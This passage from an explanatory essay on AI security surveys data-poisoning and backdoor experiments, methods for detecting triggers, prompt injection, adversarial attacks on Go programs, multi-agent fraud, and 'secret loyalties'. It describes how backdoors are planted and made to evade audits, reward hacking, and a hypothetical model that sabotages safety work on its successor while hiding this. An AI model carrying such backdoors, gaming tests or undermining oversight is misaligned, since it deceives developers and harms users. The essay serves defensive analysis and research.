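- The poisoned examples in the second experiment were requests from Michael for a bird's name, answered with names that had fallen out of use since the 19th century. The clean examples were the same requests from other users, answered with names still in use. The mixture made the model write like someone from the 19th century, but mainly when a prompt mentioned Michael.
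- The third experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games the test for a task instead of doing the task properly. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt asked for this. Developers use such requests, called inoculation prompts, to stop the habit from spreading to situations where nobody asks for it. The clean examples were normal answers under an ordinary system prompt. The researchers then asked unrelated questions and measured how often the answers were misaligned, for example by expressing harmful aims.
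- The last experiment used a small image classifier and resembled the example of the stop sign with a white square. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled as 7. The clean images were the same digits with no patch and the right labels. The test was whether a patch also made the classifier read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

| Experiment | What the rate counts, with the trigger present | Poisoned examples alone | Mixed with clean examples |
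|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | Answers in a 19th-century manner | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The language-model results in the table are for Qwen3-8B. The untrained model already gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the inoculation prompt, so the poison alone had barely any effect. Every dataset in that experiment had 970 examples, and the mixture contained a fifth as many poisoned examples as the dataset without clean data. Under the ordinary system prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%. The bird-name figures are less certain because another language model judged the answers, and Clarke and colleagues found that judge lenient.

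### Why clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. It predicts how strongly the trait appears, from 0 to 1, using two features of the prompt. The task feature is present when the prompt asks for a number list, and the trigger feature when it mentions Michael:

trait = w<sub>task</sub> × task + w<sub>trigger</sub> × trigger.

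Every poisoned example contains both the name Michael and the number-list task, so a weight of 1 on either feature and 0 on the other fits the data equally well. Training tends to reach the solution that changes the model least. The task takes up much more of each prompt than the name does, so it gets nearly all the weight. An ordinary conversation that mentions Michael doesn't involve a number list, so the student answers in English.

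The clean examples have the same task but not the trait, so a large task weight no longer fits. The name is the only feature that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, and the weight moves to it. Clarke and colleagues' formula for the trigger weight is

w<sub>trigger</sub> = 1 / (1 + c/n<sub>p</sub> + c/(a + q n<sub>c</sub>)).

Here n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are penalties that keep the task and trigger weights small. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. They set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, the model then gives these weights:

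| Clean examples | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and the trigger weight stays at 0.03. This fits the German experiment, where replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate to 0%. But in the reward-hacking experiment, one general dataset still gave 9.7% misaligned answers.

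The regression model is incomplete. With these constants, it predicts that poisoned data alone cannot raise the trigger weight above about 0.03, but Gemma 3 4B, another small open model, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a related effect in an agent with a backdoor that makes it send out login credentials when the system date is in 2026. When poisoned examples outnumbered benign ones in the training data, the agent misbehaved even without the trigger. An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden therefore also needs clean examples.

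Auditing datasets one at a time can miss this kind of backdoor. Suppose a developer buys data from several suppliers and tests each dataset by training a small model on it. The 5,000 poisoned lists would pass, because they contain no German and a model trained on them alone wouldn't respond in German, even to a prompt containing the name Michael. Another supplier's clean lists would pass too. Only a model trained on both has the backdoor. The developer would have to test the whole mixture again whenever it changed, and even then would find the backdoor only if a test prompt included the name Michael.

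The developer could instead remove whatever distinguishes one source from another. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment. They suggest standardising templates and other marks of a source before mixing data, but have not tested this as a defence. All their language-model experiments fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the effect occurs in pretraining or in much larger models.

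### What passing a test can show

A developer who can't rely on inspecting the data can test the finished model. Suppose it fails on a share p of ordinary prompts. As with repeated injection attempts, the chance of no failure in n random tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

With 10,000 tests and no failures, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%.

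That bound holds only for prompts like those tested. If a trigger occurs in one of every 10 million ordinary prompts, 10,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it. The model would rarely fail on ordinary prompts, but an attacker can put the trigger in a prompt at any time. The agent in *SilentCall* would pass any number of tests in which the system date was before 2026.

### Undetectable backdoors

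Testers can also use cleverer methods than trying random prompts to look for backdoors. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors would evade every practical method of detection. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

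Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone with a public key can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a check to the model so that it gives the answer the company wants whenever certain details of an application form a valid signature. However many applications the bank submits, finding one that activates the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature. Even someone who has seen applications with valid signatures cannot make a new one. The proof applies only when the bank can query the model but not read its parameters, because a bank that could read them might notice the check.

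The second construction stays hidden even from someone who inspects the parameters and the training data. It applies to a few simple learning methods that start by drawing random numbers, such as random Fourier features. The company runs the prescribed method on the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

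These proofs assume that the attacker controls the training, or at least its random numbers, and that the cryptographic problems are as hard as experts think. They concern classifiers, and the second construction does not cover modern language models. The proofs rule out a general method for certifying every model from an untrusted trainer, but ordinary data poisoning may still be detectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not meet their standard for undetectability.

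Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a rule for recognising a trigger is too hard for a defender to learn, it is also too hard for an attacker to teach a model through poisoned data. In the attacks he studies, the poisoned data contains prompts with and without the trigger, paired with the responses the attacker wants. The model has to learn the rule from these examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good rule.

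Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. One secret rule depended on whether the number at a single position was at least 512. The attacker's models recognised these triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but could not recognise new triggers.

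He also tried three published backdoors with subtler triggers, based on grammar, writing style or patterns of words. The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's each time.

The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and getting these is often the hardest part. Kaneko also tested a defender who used an existing search program to find likely triggers. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one string, or two that had to appear together. With ten strings, most attempts failed. This defender also knew what the backdoor would make the model write, which a real defender might not know.

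### Searching a model for triggers

Several methods try to find a trigger without being given examples. In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of that data, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these strings by how they affect the model's output and attention.

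The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. Even if they were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner works best on fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) likewise describes triggers as still hard to detect when they change or consist of a general feature such as style.

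A search can help without finding the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger could activate the backdoors it tested, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that can find clues even when no backdoor fires. In one model, the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", and the search ranked phrases about deployment highest. In another, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the search turned up role-play in archaic language. An auditor would still have to work out the trigger from such hints. Attackers can also train a model to ignore near misses by adding examples that pair only part of the trigger with a normal answer.

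Another approach is to watch the model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a model with a backdoor was about to misbehave. Given one triggered and one ordinary prompt chosen at random, the probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their training data did not contain the trigger. But these were test models with deliberately planted backdoors, and an attacker who knew about a probe might train the backdoor to avoid it.

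*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into many simpler features. In models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features only detected the trigger, but removing others could stop the backdoor's behaviour. The researchers chose the triggers themselves and compared prompts with and without them. The method can therefore help explain a known backdoor, but the experiment does not show that it can find an unknown one.

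An auditor often has less to work with than researchers do. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark for finding triggers when the auditor has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model for comparison. Some of its poisoned models were detectable through side effects, such as unusual scores on tests of truthfulness or a general weakness to jailbreaks. A developer could use such signs to decide which models to examine more closely, but a careful attacker would try to avoid producing them.

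### Defences that do not need to find the poison

Some defences limit what poisoned examples can do without identifying them. In one kind, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. If a fixed rule assigns each example to one part, it is mathematically guaranteed that a single added example can change at most one model's vote.

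Suppose 1,001 models classify an email, and 700 vote "legitimate" and 301 vote "spam". An attacker who added 199 poisoned examples could change at most 199 votes, so "legitimate" would still win by at least 501 to 500. The result is therefore certified against 199 added examples, whatever they contain.

This method is hard to apply to large language models. To guarantee an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agreed, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. The guarantee also assumes a limit on the number of poisoned examples, but a dishonest supplier could poison everything it delivers, as *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) points out.

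Their own method instead assumes different suppliers' data will have different faults. It trains one teacher model on each supplier's dataset, then has the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts. Under the simplest rule, each possible next token is scored by the lowest probability any teacher gives it, and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. If one teacher gives a brand name a probability of 90% and another gives it 0.1%, its score before rescaling is 0.1%. Finally, the method trains a fresh student model on the new answers.

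In one test, two datasets each taught a model to end its answers with a joke and start them with an unwanted word, which was different in each dataset. The student model ended 94.1% of 320 answers with a joke and never used either unwanted word. In a test of subliminal learning, number lists carried a hidden preference for pandas in one dataset and eagles in the other. The student model still told jokes in 86.2% of its answers, and its extra preference for the two animals totaled only 0.55 percentage points.

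A third test used four datasets for training a model to recognise what users were asking for, and up to three of them also contained bad medical advice. Under a stricter rule that accepted only changes shared by all four teachers, 2.5% to 5.0% of the students' medical answers were bad.

Requiring all the teachers to agree also removes useful skills that one supplier left out. The developer can require only three of the four to agree, but then three bad suppliers can poison the model. When three of the teachers had learned the bad medical advice, 36 of 80 answers under the relaxed rule were bad. One attacker could exploit this by posing as several suppliers. Narang and colleagues have not yet tested suppliers who tailor their data to defeat the method.

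## Would a more general or differently built system escape these attacks?

A system with a different design could stop obeying instructions planted in its data. But it could still act on false information, and people who can add to its training data could still poison it. A more general system may well judge its sources better than today's models do, but great skill does not guarantee this. Programs that play Go far better than any person have lost to a trick that human experts can copy. Nobody has tested an AI system that judges its sources reliably, so claims about such a system are predictions.

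### The argument for persistence

Four premises support the view that these attacks will outlast today's language models:

1. A useful autonomous system has to act on information that other people wrote.
2. It cannot verify all of that information.
3. It has privileges that some of those people lack.
4. It learns from data that it did not make.

If a system satisfies all four premises, an outsider can influence how it uses its privileges by choosing what it reads or what it learns from. None of the premises requires the system to be a language model. A human bookkeeper satisfies all four, and fraudsters do target bookkeepers. However, the premises only show that an attack is possible. A system could satisfy them all and still be so hard to fool that few attackers would bother.

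The need to act on other people's information comes from the work itself. An assistant that never read incoming email could not answer it.

How much a system can verify depends on the kind of information. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, but checking a customer's claim that a refund never arrived may require asking the bank. A more intelligent system can draw better conclusions from the evidence it has, but it can't check a claim against records that don't exist.

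An operator can withhold privileges from a system, but this makes it less useful. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that once a model has credentials, an injection can make it disclose data or make unauthorised changes. Even without credentials, a model can still give its user a misleading summary.

Learning from outside data is hard to avoid for a system that needs to know about the world, and someone may already have exploited this dependence. According to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and the text later let users bypass the model's safety rules. Robots could have the same weakness. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes how manipulated training data could teach a robot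 to misbehave when it receives a special signal, and calls the poisoning of such systems underexplored.

Prompt injection in its usual form also requires that a sentence inside the data can work as a command, which depends on how the system is built. Ordinary language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data, but another architecture might have one. Even for ordinary language models, the inseparability theorem does not prove that an attack must succeed.

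### Obeying an instruction and being deceived

Suppose a company lets an AI agent grant refunds. A customer could send the agent a message disguised as a company order to issue a refund. If the agent pays, it has obeyed an instruction found in data. The customer could instead falsely claim that a parcel never arrived. If the agent pays in that case, it has followed the company's rules but has been deceived about the facts.

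*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise separates indirect prompt injection from malicious data that contains no instructions. False data doesn't have to be text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists altered buttons and misleading screens among the ways to distort an agent's view of its situation. It warns that one false observation can lead to a bad plan, then harmful actions, and then false entries in the agent's memory, which make the mistake harder to correct.

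Real attacks often combine an instruction with a deception. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a routine message about a company restructuring, but it also claimed that the reader's AI assistant was authorized to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

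The claim about authority was false. A system that followed instructions only after working out who was entitled to give them could still be tricked, but only if it believed the claim, so prompt injection against it would be a kind of fraud.

The table compares a present-day model, a system that enforces the separation of instructions from data, and an AGI that judges its sources well. The last row is inference, since no one has tested such an AGI.

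| System | Can planted instructions control it? | Can false information mislead it? | Can attackers poison it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day model | Yes, at rates that vary widely between tests | Yes | Yes, sometimes with a few hundred documents |
| Enforced separation | No, if the separation covers every route into the system | Yes | Yes, though limits on its actions may block some of the harm |
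| AGI with good judgement | Only if it wrongly believes that the sender has authority | Probably less often, but it can't check everything | Yes, at least while it is still acquiring its judgement |

The best evidence for enforced separation comes from tests with adaptive attackers. *AutoDojo* (2026) is a benchmark that repeatedly rewords its injections to get past the defence being tested. CaMeL and ROPE resisted it best. Both restrict where each value in a tool call may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

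For example, a payment system might accept account numbers only from the owner's address book. An email, however persuasive, could not then redirect a payment to an account outside the address book. But to pay a new supplier, the agent has to get the number from somewhere else, perhaps from an invoice that could be forged.

Enforced separation also gives little protection against poisoning, because ordinary data such as a file path or a date can activate a backdoor. The surrounding software may block a forbidden action that the backdoor triggers, but it has no obvious rule to apply when the backdoor makes the model write slightly insecure code.

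An AGI could examine its own training data and reject what looked false, but it would first have to learn how to judge, and poisoned data in that early training could affect its later ability to detect poison. Even with sound judgement, it could miss harmful data that shows no visible sign of its effect, as in subliminal learning.

### Does capability bring robustness?

AI systems that don't use language can help test whether greater capability makes a system hard to attack. An attacker can make an image classifier misidentify a picture by changing its pixels slightly. These adversarial images contain no instructions. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that many classifiers match or exceed human accuracy on some tasks, yet even the best remain vulnerable.

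*Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, recounts how defences for image classifiers developed. Researchers trained classifiers on images altered in a single step, and others responded with attacks that altered images in several steps. Defensive distillation was meant to stop those attacks, but researchers found ways around it too. Each defence targeted a known attack and offered little protection against others.

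Image classifiers may fail because their vision is still worse than people's in some respects. That explanation doesn't apply to Go programs, which play better than people. Go programs should also be easy to make robust, because the rules limit an opponent's moves and the programs learn by competing.

#### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. Raising the number of positions it examines, called visits, can make it play better.

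The researchers trained an attacking program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing in such positions, and trained a new adversary.

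The new adversary exploited a different weakness, using what is now known as the cyclic attack. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring, which KataGo has failed to defend. The adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72%.

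Amateurs could beat the adversary, which had learned to exploit KataGo's mistake and little else. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

KataGo generated its own training data, so poisoning cannot explain its weakness. A system that learned nothing from outsiders would avoid data poisoning but could still have flaws that outsiders can find.

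#### Three attempts to fix the flaw

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries:

- KataGo's developer had added games that started from hand-written examples of the cyclic attack. These made up 0.08% of its training games at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
- The researchers alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo.
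- They built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, to find out whether the original architecture was to blame.

| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with hand-written examples, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| The same program | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more examples, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
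| KataGo after nine rounds | "Atari" version of the cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| The same program | The same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| The same program | Cyclic, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot make the recapture it needs because the rules forbid it. Training the adversary took only 6% as much computing power as training KataGo. Training the adversary for the "atari" attack took less than 5%.

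The defences did help. KataGo with hand-written examples never lost to the original adversary, and more search almost eliminated the "atari" attack. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power compared with finding it. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. But each defence worked mainly against attacks that were already known, and a slightly different ring could defeat it.

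KataGo's developer wrote in a comment on *Beyond the board*, a post about this research, that the "atari" attack and the attack on the vision transformer are still cyclic attacks. This suggests one deep flaw with many versions, which is more hopeful than an endless supply of unrelated flaws. People can explain to a novice how to defend against the cyclic attack, but a superhuman program did not reliably learn to do so from large numbers of examples.

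#### Newer results and what they mean for AGI

Later work has extended these tests to other games. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied programs that had learned a small poker game through self-play, and removed some of their legal moves. For one program, removing moves at random lowered its score from −0.13 to −0.89. When an adversary chose which moves to remove, the score fell to −1.89. The adversary therefore did

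(1.89 − 0.13) / (0.89 − 0.13) ≈ 2.3

times as much damage. This adversary could change the game itself, which no Go opponent can do, so the result says less about ordinary play. It does show how badly a test with random faults can underestimate a deliberate attack.

Finding weaknesses is also becoming easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a game-playing program fails and doesn't require training an adversary first. Tseng and colleagues had called for more efficient ways to find attacks so that developers could train against more of them, but attackers could use the same methods.

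The Go results are strong evidence that excellent average performance does not by itself make a system robust. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because KataGo lacks the general knowledge to notice that an opponent is playing strangely, and nobody can explain its mistake to it in words. Amateurs who understand the cyclic attack can defend against it, even though they play much worse than KataGo. A system that could reason about its own mistakes might also be able to defend against it.

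### The case that better models will cope

OpenAI says that the most effective real-world prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away information or access. It expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent would, but adds that using such a model may not always be feasible or worth the cost.

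OpenAI reports that smarter models have become less vulnerable to simple planted commands, so attackers now make their requests look plausible. Most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT try to extract private information from a conversation, and it says most of these fail because the model refuses. It doesn't give a failure rate, but tests of recent models show large improvements.

A machine could eventually resist scams better than a person. Many scams work because the victim is tired, rushed or not paying attention. An AI agent could check the hundredth invoice as carefully as the first, and compare each one with years of correspondence. It could also ask its owner about any unusual request, if its operator accepted the delay.

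Defenders have advantages of their own:

- They can inspect the model's parameters and reasoning, which an outside attacker usually can't see.
- They can run an exact copy of the agent through millions of simulated attacks before release. No employer can do that with an employee.
- They can update every copy that they host. A company that discovers a new scam has to warn its staff one by one, and some will forget.

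OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser relies on these advantages. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes the company as "optimistic" that finding attacks and responding quickly will keep reducing the risk. The Go results partly support this, since a known attack was easy to stop.

An agent that attackers sometimes deceive could also still be useful if safeguards limit the harm. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects customers to mislead the worker sometimes, so its software caps refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI applies the same idea to ChatGPT with Safe Url, which checks whether the agent is about to send private information to an outsider.

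### Replies to the optimistic case

Identical copies are easy to update, but they also share every flaw. Suppose 1,000 companies each employ a clerk, and a scam has an independent 1% chance of fooling each clerk. It will probably fool about ten. If all the companies use the same AI agent instead, there may be a 1% chance that the scam fools every agent and a 99% chance that it fools none. The average number of victims is the same, but an attacker can test scams on a private copy and send out only one that works. Systems that aren't copies can share flaws too, as the cyclic attack showed when it transferred between Go programs built by different teams.

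Better models also help attackers, who can use them to write more convincing messages and search for weaknesses. *AutoDojo* argues that a defence based on recognising malicious content is at a disadvantage because the attacker "always moves last", after seeing what the defender has deployed. Quick updates reduce this advantage by letting the defender respond, but they don't help the first victims or anyone whose losses are irreversible.

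In December 2025, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams that target people. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called the comparison misleading because phishing exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the developer can fix. The Decoder objected that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or at least makes it seem acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do.

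This criticism is fair for present models. They can follow a planted command that no competent assistant would mistake for an employer's, and advice to users does not fix this. The criticism applies less to OpenAI's March 2026 post, which asks developers to design systems that limit the damage. The comparison would also become more accurate if future systems stopped confusing data with commands and failed only when someone lied to them convincingly.

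Other critics doubt that testing and retraining are enough. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, told Nolan that these methods catch obvious failures without changing "the underlying dynamic". He wants clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's own account partly supports him. The company says that detecting a well-made injection is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and it does not rely on the model's judgement alone.

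### What Google DeepMind's plans for AGI assume

Two papers from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind show how these attacks fit into plans for AGI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on misuse and on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To prevent misuse, the paper proposes using security, access restrictions, monitoring and safeguards in the model to keep people who want to do harm from accessing dangerous capabilities.

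This strategy only partly applies to indirect prompt injection. Restricting who may use a powerful model would not stop a stranger from emailing malicious instructions to someone else's agent, although monitoring might still catch the harmful action.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) hypothesise, without predicting a date, that AGI may first appear as a network of specialised agents, none of which is generally intelligent on its own. They warn that attackers could plant "agent traps", which they describe as a form of indirect prompt injection, in web pages or databases that the agents share.

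Their plan therefore includes cleaning the agents' inputs and monitoring their outputs. Each agent would need a certificate of robustness before joining the network, with new tests as methods improve. Some agents would judge other agents' work, and Tomašev and colleagues note that these judges also need protection from manipulation. The plan treats injection as a continuing threat even if the network as a whole reaches AGI.

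They expect layered defences to work well if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. But they also say many of the agents may be copies of one model, which they consider useful for coordination. If the agents' judges were copies of that model too, one injection might fool both the agents and the judges.

### Why the stakes grow

Even if each attack becomes less likely to succeed, the total harm can rise. Suppose an agent encounters N attacks a year, each succeeds with probability p, and each success costs L on average. The expected yearly loss is

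N × p × L.

Now suppose a better model reduces p to a tenth of its old value. Its owner responds by letting it read ten times as much outside text and control ten times as much money. If attacks increase in proportion to the reading, the expected loss becomes

10N × (p/10) × 10L = 10NpL,

ten times the original. The numbers are invented, but people do tend to give more work and more access to agents that perform well.

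A more autonomous agent also does more between human checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, forecasts that if the present trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 handle tasks that take a person weeks. During such a task, an agent might read thousands of pages and build later steps on an early mistake.

A future system with continual learning would keep training on what it read during use, so a single web page could combine the two attacks, misleading the system immediately and poisoning it for later tasks. Copies of the system would also be harder to update, because they would no longer be identical after different experiences. But the system could learn from attacks as they happen. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind for Go-playing systems.

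Attacks could do even more harm when AI systems help build other AI systems. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code being added to its main codebase. Another copy of Claude reviews each proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site. Human review has become a bottleneck.

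An attacker who compromised such a coding agent might be able to alter the software that trains or tests the next model. If the same model wrote and reviewed the code, a backdoor in it could affect both steps. Anthropic has not reported this happening.

Anthropic also describes a future in which AI systems design and train their successors without people, though it says this is not inevitable. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, as writing that each version of Claude "could be built by the version before it". Anthropic worries that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build new ones, until people lose control of them. This concern is about accidental misalignment, but something an attacker planted could pass from one model to the next in the same way.

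### Hidden loyalties

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarizes a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, says that a model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. The paper classifies these loyalties by how widely they apply and how much freedom the model has in choosing its actions. They range from a simple backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed response, to a model that would continually look for ways to help that actor and choose the means itself.

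The post *A research agenda for secret loyalties* argues that the motive for such attacks grows as AI systems take on more responsibilities, including developing their successors. It calls the problem "neglected but tractable".

Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack set in late 2028. Foreign intelligence officers plant data in public code repositories, and an AI company trains its coding agent on it. The agent then adds subtle security holes only to American software, doing what would otherwise have required thousands of separate break-ins. The company discovers this nine months later, when nobody can easily tell which code is safe.

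The attack in this story uses a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for an attacker in varied situations, but that later models may acquire them.

It is also unclear who could plant such a complex loyalty. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a post on threats and defences, says an outsider probably could not do it through pretraining data, because they would see too little of the training to know whether the attack was working. It calls using AI systems to research new backdoor methods the most dangerous route. An employee with access to later training would also have better information than an outsider posting text on the web.

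The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* describes how a model might pass a loyalty on to its successor. The model could behave normally until it recognised that it was working on the safety of a new model, then sabotage that work and make sure the new model had the same loyalty. This case is hypothetical, and the model would need to be able to recognise its situation and hide its actions from other checks.

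The successor might also pick up the loyalty from training data that the older model wrote. Subliminal learning makes this possible in principle, but it normally requires both models to start from the same parameters, so it would be less likely in a successor trained from scratch.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small test models with a planted loyalty. They found that questioning the models rarely exposed the loyalty unless auditors knew whom it served. They did find poisoned examples when they used a model from a different developer to check the training data. A company that let one model both write and screen its successor's training data would lose this independent check.

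## What changes when agents pass work to one another?

When agents work together, an outsider's text can reach an agent that never reads outside documents, after another agent has reworded it and with nothing to show where it came from. In several experiments, pipelines of agents ran malicious code that the same models usually refused to run when a user asked directly. Testing each agent separately can miss such attacks. But dividing the work also lets a developer deny access to money to the agent that reads outside documents, which can make a pipeline safer than one agent that does everything.

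### An invoice passes through three agents

Suppose a furniture maker uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The reader summarises incoming invoices, the planner turns each summary into tasks, and the payment agent carries out the tasks. Only the payment agent can change supplier records or send money.

A fraudster copies an £18,400 invoice from a furniture maker's timber supplier and adds a note. It gives a new bank account and claims that the furniture maker's finance department has approved the change.

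1. The reader reports the amount, the due date and the new account, and adds that finance has approved the change. A careful summary would have said that the invoice claims this. Here the claim reaches the planner as the reader's own finding.
2. The planner never sees the invoice. From the summary it writes two tasks: enter the new account in the supplier's record, then pay £18,400.
3. The payment agent updates the record. Before paying, it checks that the order came from the planner and that the account matches the record. Both checks pass, because the record now holds the fraudster's number, and the money goes out.

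| Stage | Form of the fraudster's claim | Apparent source | What can follow from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice | A note in a document | Whoever sent the invoice | A line in a summary |
| Summary | A statement of fact | The reader | A task |
| Task | An order | The planner | A payment |

No agent obeyed an instruction in the invoice, so separating instructions from data would not have prevented the payment. Any label marking the invoice as untrusted could also have been lost in the reading agent's summary.

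*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes the same shifts in general terms, noting that one agent may treat another's message as evidence and that a retrieved document may become a constraint on a plan. In many systems, an agent called an orchestrator divides a job among subagents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the subagents typically carry out its instructions without independently verifying them.

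Confidence scores can make this worse. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an approving agent may treat another agent's score as independent validation, even though it cannot check where that agent's analysis came from. In the invoice case, the reader might report 95% confidence that it copied the account number correctly, and the planner could mistake this for 95% confidence that the account belongs to the supplier.

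### How much protection do three agents give?

Suppose each agent fails to stop 5% of fraudulent invoices. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125%, one invoice in 8,000.

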